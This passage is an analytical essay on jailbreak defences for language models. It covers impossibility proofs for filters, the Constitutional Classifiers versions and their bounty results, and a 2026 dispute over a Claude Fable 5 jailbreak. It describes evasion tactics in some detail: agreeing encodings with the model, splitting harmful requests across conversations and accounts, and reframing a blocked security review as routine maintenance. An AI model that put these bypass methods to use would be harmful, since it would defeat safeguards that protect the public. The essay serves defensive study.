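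In the condition for a profitable attack, the tax lowers V, the value of a successful use. More capable models raise V and, on this evidence, also shrink the tax.

### Behaviour that training makes rare

No number of tests can show that a filter has no gaps. In several theoretical papers, researchers have studied whether a gap must always exist.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, consider a model without a separate filter. They treat it as a mixture of a badly behaved component, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊:

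P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P is the probability that the model gives to each text, and α is the weight of the badly behaved component before anyone enters a prompt. Safety training can make α very small. Each sentence has a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good).

The theorem has three assumptions. First, α is greater than zero. Second, the average score of P₋ is never above some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. Third, text from the two components differs enough to tell them apart. The number β measures this difference: each further sentence from P₋ raises the log-odds in favour of P₋ by at least β on average.

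Under these assumptions, there is always a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any small ε. Its length in sentences is

(1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4).

The prompt acts as evidence about which component is writing, and enough evidence outweighs even a tiny α. If α is one in a billion, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives a prompt length of about five sentences. If further training makes the bad component a thousand times rarer, the length rises only to a little over six. Both values of α and the value of β are within the ranges Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models.

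Generating 100 answers and showing the user only the best-behaved one helps little, because the attacker needs just one more sentence or so. Built-in safety instructions help more, because the attacker's prompt must grow in proportion to the length of the instructions. Wolf and colleagues suggest that a strict limit on prompt length could also work in theory. They also found signs that safety training lowers α and raises β, and they conjecture that it makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out.

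The theorem applies only to behaviour that training has made rare but not eliminated. The estimates for Llama come from traits such as agreeableness, and making a model disagreeable differs from getting competent help with a weapon, which depends on what the model knows. Under the theorem, the prompt that produces the behaviour need not look innocent, so a separate classifier might recognise it.

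### Judging text by its meaning

A separate classifier has its own limits. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) examine filters that judge text by its meaning. Their first argument concerns requests that contain computer programs. Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a permitted way. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory.

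Their second argument does cover texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can put its answer into any reversible code the user specifies, that the user can decode it, and that the filter receives only the encoded answer, not the code. Any harmless-looking text could then be an encoded harmful text, so a filter that had to catch harmful content in every possible encoding would have to block everything.

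The weak point is the assumption about what the filter sees. Anthropic's output classifier also reads the request, which may reveal the code. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result doesn't cover such a filter, although the filter would still face the problem with programs.

It would also face their third argument, that harmless parts can be combined into a harmful whole. Ransomware, for example, consists of functions that can each have an innocent use. A user can request them in separate conversations and combine them afterwards. A filter that judges each conversation alone may find nothing to block, and making it more accurate won't help, because each part really is harmless. In the extreme case, a filter that permits only two different answers can leak any text, because each answer can convey one bit.

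How much an attacker gains by splitting a request into harmless parts depends on what the attacker already knows. Any set of instructions can be split into letters, which are harmless, but someone who can put the letters in the right order doesn't need the model. Splitting is most useful to an expert who knows which parts to ask for and wants to save time. It is less useful to the novice that Clymer and colleagues worry about, unless the model also supplies the overall plan, which Glukhov and colleagues think may be possible.

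The argument also assumes that the filter keeps no record of a conversation after it ends. A developer who reviews all of an account's requests has a better chance of noticing the pattern, although an attacker can spread the parts over several accounts.

### Filters that use less computation than the model

Developers run filters on every request, so they usually want them to be much cheaper to run than the model itself. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, show that this economy can be exploited. Their main theorem assumes that:

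- the filter runs significantly faster than the model;
- its designers can test the model beforehand, but the filter can't examine the model's internal workings while in use;
- innocent prompts are varied enough that the filter can't simply memorise them;
- it is possible to lock a message so that opening it takes a set amount of computation, which is a common assumption in cryptography.

The conclusion is that, for some models, no filter with less computing time than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones, because the filter doesn't have enough time to decode them.

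The theorem doesn't show that every model is like this, because Ball and colleagues designed one for the proof. They acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016 an attacker stole more than $60 million in cryptocurrency through a flaw in Ethereum, a system for running automated contracts. People had once regarded the flaw as a theoretical curiosity. This precedent is a good reason not to dismiss the theorem, but it doesn't indicate how many undetectable prompts an ordinary model has.

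Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that check the model's answers, and this one holds even if the filter is more powerful than the model. It applies only where harm is difficult to recognise from the answer, as in their example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain kinds of client. They note that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Instructions for making a nerve agent are probably closer to the easy case, at least for a classifier with expert knowledge of chemistry.

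They conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. But a developer who controls both the model and the filter can get around the theorem about prompts by letting the filter read the model's internal workings, or by giving it about as much computation as the model. The second option could roughly double the computation needed for every request, including legitimate ones.

### What a proof says about cost

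Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) brought this kind of argument to a wider audience. Its title reasonably summarizes what the proofs suggest about filters in general, though such holes can be very hard to find.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (November 2026) separates these two questions most clearly. If a model can produce every possible text, a perfect filter exists only when some procedure can always determine whether a text is forbidden. For rules with no such procedure, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes, and one that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many harmless texts. But the paper sets no minimum for the average error, because infinitely many mistakes can still be a tiny share of all texts. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026), which proves a limit for one class of defences against prompt injection,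 likewise warns against concluding that defence is futile.

A low average error matters more to honest users than to attackers, who look for the mistakes on purpose. For attackers, the effort this search takes matters most, and the proofs barely address it. Wolf and colleagues come closest by calculating how long a prompt must be to jailbreak a model, but they don't estimate how much effort it would take to find one that also gets past a separate classifier.

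Suppose one in 10,000 of the prompts an attacker can generate gets past a filter, and the attacker tries them at random. The first success will take 10,000 tries on average. If the developer allows unlimited attempts, a program can make them cheaply. If the developer closes each account after 20 blocked requests, the attacker will need about 500 accounts. These cost $500 at $1 each, or $50,000 if identity checks raise the price to $100 each. Real attackers learn from their failures and would need fewer tries, but limits on accounts would still add to their costs, even with no change to the filter.

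Patching doesn't remove the limit either, because the updated filter will have its own gaps, but it makes the attacker search again. Another proof shows that no fixed set of guardrails is robust against every adaptive prompt. On that basis, NIST, the US government's standards institute, argues that developers should keep monitoring and updating their systems instead of securing them once.

The proofs count against only the strictest of the four meanings of winning, in which no jailbreak exists. They rule out a general guarantee but allow exceptions. For example, Glukhov and colleagues point out that a developer could restrict a model to a list of approved requests and answers, but the model would then be much less useful.

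The proofs don't settle whether defenders can win in the economic sense, by keeping jailbreaking difficult from one generation of models to the next. But Ball and colleagues' theorem suggests that doing so may become more expensive. If a model grows and its filter doesn't, the gap in computation between them widens, so the developer may have to spend more on filtering to prevent this.

The proofs don't count against replacing the filter as the main protection, and Glukhov and colleagues recommend moving in that direction. They want developers to treat the misuse of language models as a computer security problem and manage it with access controls and user monitoring as well as better classifiers.

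## Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 to 2026

The proofs don't show how much work a good filter makes for an attacker, or how much it burdens the developer and honest users. The fullest public figures on both are for Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that Anthropic introduced in early 2025 and has rebuilt several times since. For several versions, the company has published how often attackers succeeded, how much traffic the filter refused and how much computing it needed.

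### From written rules to a working filter

The constitution is a list of plain-English rules for which content is allowed and which is forbidden. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used rules for chemical weapons that allowed explanations of high-school chemistry and forbade help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. They found it essential to list the allowed content too, because otherwise the classifiers refuse too many harmless requests.

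A language model without refusal training then writes questions of every kind on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software varies these examples by translating them, rewording them and putting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones. The team adds harmless text from contractors to show the classifiers what ordinary requests look like. Because software writes most of the examples, Anthropic can change a rule and generate new training data without waiting for real attacks.

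The input classifier reads each prompt. It also learns to block users' attempts to agree on a code with the model, the tactic behind Glukhov and colleagues' argument about encoded answers. As the model writes its reply, the output classifier estimates, after every word or part of a word, the chance that the finished reply will be harmful. It cuts the reply off if the estimate passes a threshold. A filter that checked only finished replies would either delay every answer or act after the user had read it.

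Training the output classifier is awkward because each example has one label for the whole reply, and a harmful reply may begin with several harmless sentences. If pₜ is the estimate after t words, the training software compares the label with

(1 − ω)·pₜ + ω·max(p₁, …, pₜ).

During training, the weight ω rises from 0 to 1, which gradually shifts the comparison from the current estimate to the highest estimate so far. The highest estimate is what matters in use, because a single estimate above the threshold ends the reply. The team starts with the current estimate because training on the maximum alone can be unstable.

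### The automated test

Anthropic tested the classifiers with 10,000 jailbreak prompts it generated from ten questions about chemical weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 86% of the prompts without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. Some prompts disguised the questions in ways that the team had kept out of the training data, and no single disguise got answers to all ten questions.

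The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a random sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase Anthropic notes was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

All 10,000 prompts were fixed before the test began, so nobody adjusted an attack after seeing it fail. Image defences had often done well on tests like this and then failed against adaptive attacks. Anthropic also ran two different programmes that paid people to attack the classifiers.

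### The bounty and the public demonstration

| | Bounty programme | Demonstration, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated effort | Over 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Questions | 10 | 8 |
| Feedback | Usually one retry, after learning which answers passed | Automatic grading during the contest |
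| People who got through every question | None | 4 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | 1, and 1 borderline |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

The bounty programme came first and ran for two months. Participants sent in 113 reports, and none contained answers to all ten questions, even though an answer counted if it had half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. When the team required full detail, the most successful participant had answers to only six questions across all their reports.

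Sharma and colleagues use this result to estimate the effect on someone attempting a long technical process. They assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and a partial answer otherwise. If partial answers were useless, someone with ten steps to complete would get everything they needed only 0.6% of the time. The team presents this as an illustration. It assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, whereas in the bounty only four reports succeeded on one question and more than 30 succeeded on another.

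The prototype's larger problem was that it refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website. No company could sell a chatbot like that, so the bounty shows only that a filter can stop most skilled attackers if false positives don't matter. Many of the high-scoring reports exploited the grading rather than the filter, for instance with very long answers that touched on enough of the expected topics.

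The team traced one apparent universal jailbreak to a software error. The system had sent up to about a hundred more words after the output classifier signaled it to stop. Attackers can exploit weaknesses in the surrounding code as well as in the classifier, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* later listed reliable infrastructure as a security requirement.

In the public demonstration, no participant passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four did so on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argues that the contest was easier than a real attack because participants got quick verdicts from the grader, while a criminal would have to test an answer by following the instructions, and because the company did not patch the classifiers during the week. Both points are fair, but the participants had only a week, and there was no prize for the first two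 days, so a patient attacker with a strong motive might do better.

The classifiers seem to have supplied nearly all of the protection. On a sample of prompts from the bounty, attacks succeeded 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one trained to refuse. An input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low because many participants had reworded the questions until the answers were no longer very harmful.

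### Reading the prompt and the reply together

Further testing showed that separate input and output classifiers were weak against attacks in which the prompt and reply looked harmless separately but were harmful when read together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes their replacement, an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then continuously checks the reply in the context of that prompt.

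The team counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever one attack got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Participants found 13 of these in 695,000 attempts on the separate classifiers and two in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 were universal, meaning they got answers to all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours each to find. The exchange classifier had one universal jailbreak, which took 100 hours to find.

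The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing than the pair it replaced, because a larger model now had to process every reply. Anthropic put a classifier about a third of the size in front of it. The smaller one checks all traffic and passes the roughly 10% it flags as suspicious to the larger one. Frequent false alarms are acceptable at this first stage because they use some extra computing time but don't lead to refusals.

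Nobody in the bounty for this two-stage version found a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the bounty did, but they needed automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty that ends with no universal jailbreak therefore gives limited assurance, even after more than half a million attempts.

### A probe inside the model

The newest of the four versions replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which reads numbers that the guarded model has already computed. As a language model processes text, it produces thousands of internal values at each step, called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

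p = σ(W·ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations, W is the list of weights, and b is a constant. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training on conversations labelled harmful or harmless determines W and b.

A probe needs little extra computation because the model has already done almost all of the work. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues using Google's Gemma 3 models, a probe on the version with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each word or part of a word. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

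The probe also has to score unfinished replies. If two conversations open identically and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening, although nothing harmful has happened yet. The team instead gives each position t a weight proportional to exp(zₜ/τ), where zₜ is the probe's raw score, averaged over the last 16 positions, and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. Positions that the probe scores as harmless add almost nothing to the training loss, so it can rate the opening as safe without penalty. If the probe confidently scores a position in a harmless conversation as harmful, that position gets a large weight and a heavy penalty. Averaging the scores keeps one odd word from triggering a refusal.

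If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the exchange. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe 55% of the weight and the classifier 45%. This works better than combining two separate classifiers because the probe tends to make different mistakes from the classifier, though their failures still aren't independent.

Ball and colleagues' theorem about low-compute filters doesn't apply to a probe, because a probe reads the model's internal activations. Anthropic also argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate these activations than the model's replies. That is plausible, but a filter the theorem doesn't cover can still be insecure, so evidence that the probe is secure has to come from people trying to beat it.

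### What each version gained

The number of attempts per high-risk vulnerability is a rough measure of how much effort attackers needed against each version. The last two columns divide that number by the refusal rate and by the amount of compute used, scaled so that the separate classifiers equal 1.

| Version | Attempts per vulnerability | Traffic refused | Computing cost | Effort per refusal | Effort per unit of computing |
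|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 53,000 | 0.073% | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Exchange classifier | 113,000 | 0.038% | 150 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Two-stage | 114,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 | 4.3 | 7.7 |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 | 5.4 | 106 |

Most of the hundredfold gain in the last column comes from using less compute. Compute use fell by a factor of almost 29 between the oldest version and the newest, while attacker effort rose by a factor of less than four. Anthropic estimates that the newest version uses roughly 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

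The rise in the effort needed to find a jailbreak is less certain than the fall in cost. Participants found only one high-risk vulnerability in the newest version, in about 198,000 attempts and 1,700 hours. At the rate for the separate classifiers, they would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. They found no universal jailbreak, but at the older rate they would have expected only about one, so this could easily be luck too. But Anthropic had made the later contests more attractive and easier to prepare for, with a top reward of $35,000 and sample questions that included their marking criteria, so the true gain may be larger than the table suggests.

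The gain is very small when measured by the hours successful attackers spent. The four universal jailbreaks of the separate classifiers took an average of 27 hours, by the finders' own estimates. The single high-risk vulnerability in the newest version took 30 hours and wasn't universal. Better filters seem to have reduced the number of people who succeed more than they have slowed down the best attackers.

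Anthropic describes the newest refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system. That figure compares 0.05% with the 0.38-point increase in the 2025 test, which was based on about 19 conversations. Compared with the separate classifiers in the table, which were measured on live traffic, the drop is about a third, and the newest version refuses more than the two before it. These rates are also averages across all Claude users, most of whom never ask about toxins or pathogens. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers they compared it with, so scientists' harmless requests are probably refused more often than the average suggests.

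### Patterns across many queries

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported an automated attack that beat the strongest deployed classifiers, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's. The institute concluded that developers should look for suspicious patterns across many queries, because a defence that checks one interaction at a time is unlikely to be enough.

The bounty figures give some idea of what such monitoring could add. Anthropic counted attempts only from participants who had more than 5% of their requests blocked, so the 198,000 attempts on the newest version must have included at least 9,900 blocked requests. If a developer closed every account after 20 blocks, the same attempts would have used up about 500 accounts or more. An average honest user, refused once in 2,000 requests, would make 40,000 requests before reaching the limit. A toxicologist might reach it much sooner,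 so the developer would need a way to restore accounts closed by mistake.

Attackers can also open many accounts and send a few requests from each. The developer then has to recognise that requests from apparently unrelated users belong to the same search. This is closer to what Google and Cloudflare do when they score visits than to judging the meaning of a prompt.

### Other developers and later models

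OpenAI uses a similar arrangement. *Constitutional Classifiers++* says that in OpenAI's 2025 systems, a fast classifier checked whether a conversation concerned a sensitive topic such as biology, and a more compute-intensive classifier read only the conversations that did. Anthropic's first stage looks for jailbreak attempts instead. A topic is probably easier to recognise than a disguised attack, but a topic filter also sends every harmless biology question to the second classifier.

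Anthropic's filters became stricter again when its models became more capable. SecurityWeek reported that more than 1,000 hours of bounty testing found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5's classifiers before the model's launch in 2026. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the 2025 demonstration took about 3,700 hours to produce one. Anthropic also blocked almost all biology requests when it launched the model.

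A blocked request no longer had to end in a refusal, because Fable 5 handed it to Claude Opus 5, which was less capable in biology. A false positive therefore left the user with a weaker answer instead of none. In August, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company reduced these handovers by about 85%. It rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. The work took several weeks, much longer than the daily updates in Clymer and colleagues' scheme, but it changed the filter's whole boundary rather than just its response to a few known attacks. Patients asking about lab results benefited most. Fable 5 still handed over requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, where legitimate research can resemble weapons work.

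The boundary can move in either direction. In September, Anthropic announced in its system card for Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin in computer security because the model had become more capable in that area. The company had still reduced false positives below their level at Fable 5's launch, and it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

The November 2026 system card covers Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. They differ only in their safeguards, with Mythos allowing more in biology and computer security (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, but organisations have to apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Someone who got past Fable's extra safeguards would therefore have roughly the abilities that Anthropic reserves for approved organisations.

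Those abilities are also growing. According to a passage of the card that Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that the work teams had done with Mythos 5.2 in a biology exercise would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. If harmful projects benefit similarly, a jailbreak of Fable 5.2 would be considerably more useful to an attacker than one of Opus 5.5.

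## The shutdown and return of Claude Fable 5, June to July 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. Three days later it withdrew the model because the US government objected to a jailbreak. The model returned on July 1 with a stricter filter. The two sides mostly disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and they had no agreed way to measure that.

### From launch to shutdown

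Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. The two differ in their safeguards, and Anthropic doubled the staff working on Fable 5's in the month before launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, company staff, private testers and the US and UK governments spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, an outside review, judged the filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model.

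Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were also testing Fable 5 and found a way to get security help that the filters were supposed to block. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call on another subject with White House officials, who encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, but added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. This account comes from unnamed people familiar with Amazon. The company has said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

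Accounts of the next day, Friday June 12, conflict. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he refused (Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026)). A source close to Anthropic says the first call contained no details, only a request to take the model down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything (Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026)). An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company. Most of these sources are anonymous, and all had a side in the dispute.

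At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)). The government also treats giving a foreign national access inside the United States as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

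Lutnick relied on a 2018 export control law. Experts told Reuters that his authority was doubtful because the rules cover exports, whereas customers use AI models remotely (Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)). The Commerce Department had often sent companies similar private letters about sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

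### What the Amazon researchers had found

The fullest outside account of Amazon's report is by Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and created some of the first programmes that pay people to report software flaws. Anthropic gave her the report and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic isn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review but helped when they presented the work as routine maintenance. After several manual steps, they had scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris says this isn't a bypass, because defenders find, fix and test flaws this way every day. In her view, no developer can remove the ability without making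 the model worse at fixing bugs.

When Anthropic repeated the work with weaker models, several of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and all eight models Anthropic tried could write such code too, even the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. These results come from Anthropic's own tests, though Moussouris agrees that other leading models would find the same flaws.

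The exploit is the weakest point in Anthropic's defence. Anthropic's June 12 statement mentioned only minor, previously known flaws, and the company acknowledged the exploit code on June 30. Under Anthropic's published rules for Fable 5's filters, the model shouldn't write exploits automatically. The exploit therefore looks like a real safeguard failure, even if the code gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from a weaker model.

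More than 80 security executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. They argued that models of this class are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely good, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Moussouris, who also signed, says the other signatories hadn't yet read Amazon's report. The letter is good evidence of what professionals thought of the policy but adds little about the jailbreak.

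### The government's case

Sacks bases his argument on Anthropic's own warnings. The company had held back its first Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities, and according to Sacks it had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. He argues that if only the guardrails separate such a model from the public, it is hard to call a way around them anything but serious. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models.

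Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, defended the order before Congress in July. He said it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global (2026)). He declined to confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns beforehand. He acknowledged that other departments had not reviewed the order, but said the law didn't require them to.

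Anthropic's retest only partly addresses the government's concern. It shows that the researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that they couldn't have got from a weaker model. But they were working with known and planted flaws, so the retest can't show whether the same approach would have led Fable 5 to new flaws that only a Mythos-class model could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities. Administration officials told Fox Business that it opened up the full cyber abilities of Mythos, but Moussouris's description of the report doesn't support that claim.

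Officials who couldn't resolve this in an afternoon had some reason to want the model offline while they investigated. Mowshowitz takes a similar view in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. He thinks there was no jailbreak, but that Anthropic should still have taken Fable 5 down and that a government asserting an emergency deserves some deference. This argument justifies a pause of a few days better than an 18-day worldwide shutdown, during which the government had time to run the test itself.

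### The return

The government relaxed the controls in two steps. On June 26 it let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5 (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks". Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) says it wasn't clear which changes or promises had persuaded officials.

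Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the remaining answers may contain some information but not enough to help an attacker. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both "extraordinarily strong", though both claims come only from Anthropic.

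Even if the 99% figure is exact, it covers only one technique and doesn't measure how well the defence works against others.

The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that coding and debugging are the daily work of defence. She argues that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, while attackers can turn to foreign and open-weight models.

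### How a safety margin makes a jailbreak minor

Anthropic classifies the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June as minor because they unlocked little beyond the safety margin, meaning requests that the filter blocks even though they are probably harmless.

Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100, and requests that score 80 or more are dangerous. If the developer blocks everything above 60, the requests between 60 and 80 form the margin. If a disguise lowers any request's score by 15 points, a request that normally scores 70 now scores 55 and gets through, but one that normally scores 80 now scores 65 and is still blocked. The attacker has beaten the filter but gained only answers that were probably harmless. If the developer had set the threshold at 75, the same disguise would have let through dangerous requests that normally score up to 90.

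A disguise is harmless if it lowers a request's score by less than the width of the margin. The margin works well against disguises that make a request look slightly safer, but much less well against one that hides the purpose completely, because that may lower the score by more than any margin customers would tolerate.

Customers already tolerated many refusals. In one independent test, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on graduate-level science questions, the second-best result of any model. When the testers counted refusals as failures, its score fell to 55.56% and its rank to 94th (*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*).

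A wide margin also has a political disadvantage. Blocking a larger number of harmless requests creates more ways to get past the filter without learning anything dangerous, and each of them can be reported as a jailbreak. Anthropic had the stricter filter and had to explain a jailbreak, although it said that other public models found the flaws in Amazon's demonstration without a bypass.

Others claimed more serious jailbreaks. The researcher known as Pliny the Liberator announced one within days of the launch, and Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, accepted that someone had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that it had no evidence that anyone had bypassed its strongest safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* points out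 that getting a model to answer instead of refusing is different from defeating the separate classifier that monitors it.

Pliny reportedly claimed later that he had a universal jailbreak in July and was withholding it, but this remains unconfirmed. Anthropic had said on June 30 that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, and in September it still reported no evidence of a critical one. However, Anthropic could not rule out a technique that someone had kept secret.

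### Narrowing the margin in biology

A developer can launch a model with a broad safety filter and narrow the filter later, as Anthropic did when it retrained Fable 5's biology filter in August. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it built a more precise filter, making programmers and lawyers wait because of a problem in biology.

The company had more reason for caution in biology than in computer security, because its tests suggested that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help they couldn't find elsewhere. Legitimate research can also look like weapons work. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic parts of snake venom, and they have to grow a live pathogen to make a live vaccine against it.

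Anthropic checked that the narrower filter still generally blocked harmful requests and professional research with possible harmful uses. The 85% cut in handovers to a weaker model measures the benefit to honest users. Any loss of security is unknown, because Anthropic's announcement includes no figure for how well the filter resists jailbreaks after the change.

### A scale for severity

In July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its five levels are 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores to find the level.

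| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Gives expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single flaw | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Needs months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public |

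If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops and assigns level 0. Otherwise, assessors can raise the calculated level, for example when a narrow technique has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, the jailbreak would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same output today would gain an attacker nothing, because every security scanner detects the flaw, so the capability gain level would be 0.

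This restates the condition for a profitable attack, since the value of a jailbreak includes only what the attacker couldn't get more easily elsewhere. It also favours Anthropic's side of the June dispute. If the retest with weaker models is right, Amazon's technique would score at or near zero for capability gain and probably rank at the bottom of the scale. Anthropic drafted the scale soon after losing access to its own market over that technique, so outsiders have good reason to check the scoring rules before adopting them.

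The scale's baseline depends on other companies' models. If a rival releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, every jailbreak of Fable 5 is rated less severe, even though the world has become more dangerous. Governments therefore can't use the scale to judge whether the models on the market are safe enough as a group, though developers can use it to decide which jailbreak to fix first.

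Adding the scores can also give the same total to jailbreaks that differ greatly in danger. Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 4. A famous, easy trick with little effect might score 1 for gain, 1 for breadth and 4 on each of the other two axes, for a total of 10. A secret technique that gives experts powerful help with many kinds of attack might score 4, 4, 2 and 0, which is also 10. Most people would worry more about the second. Allowing judges to raise a level helps, but it makes the result depend on their discretion again, which the scale was meant to avoid.

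### How much failure the authorities accept

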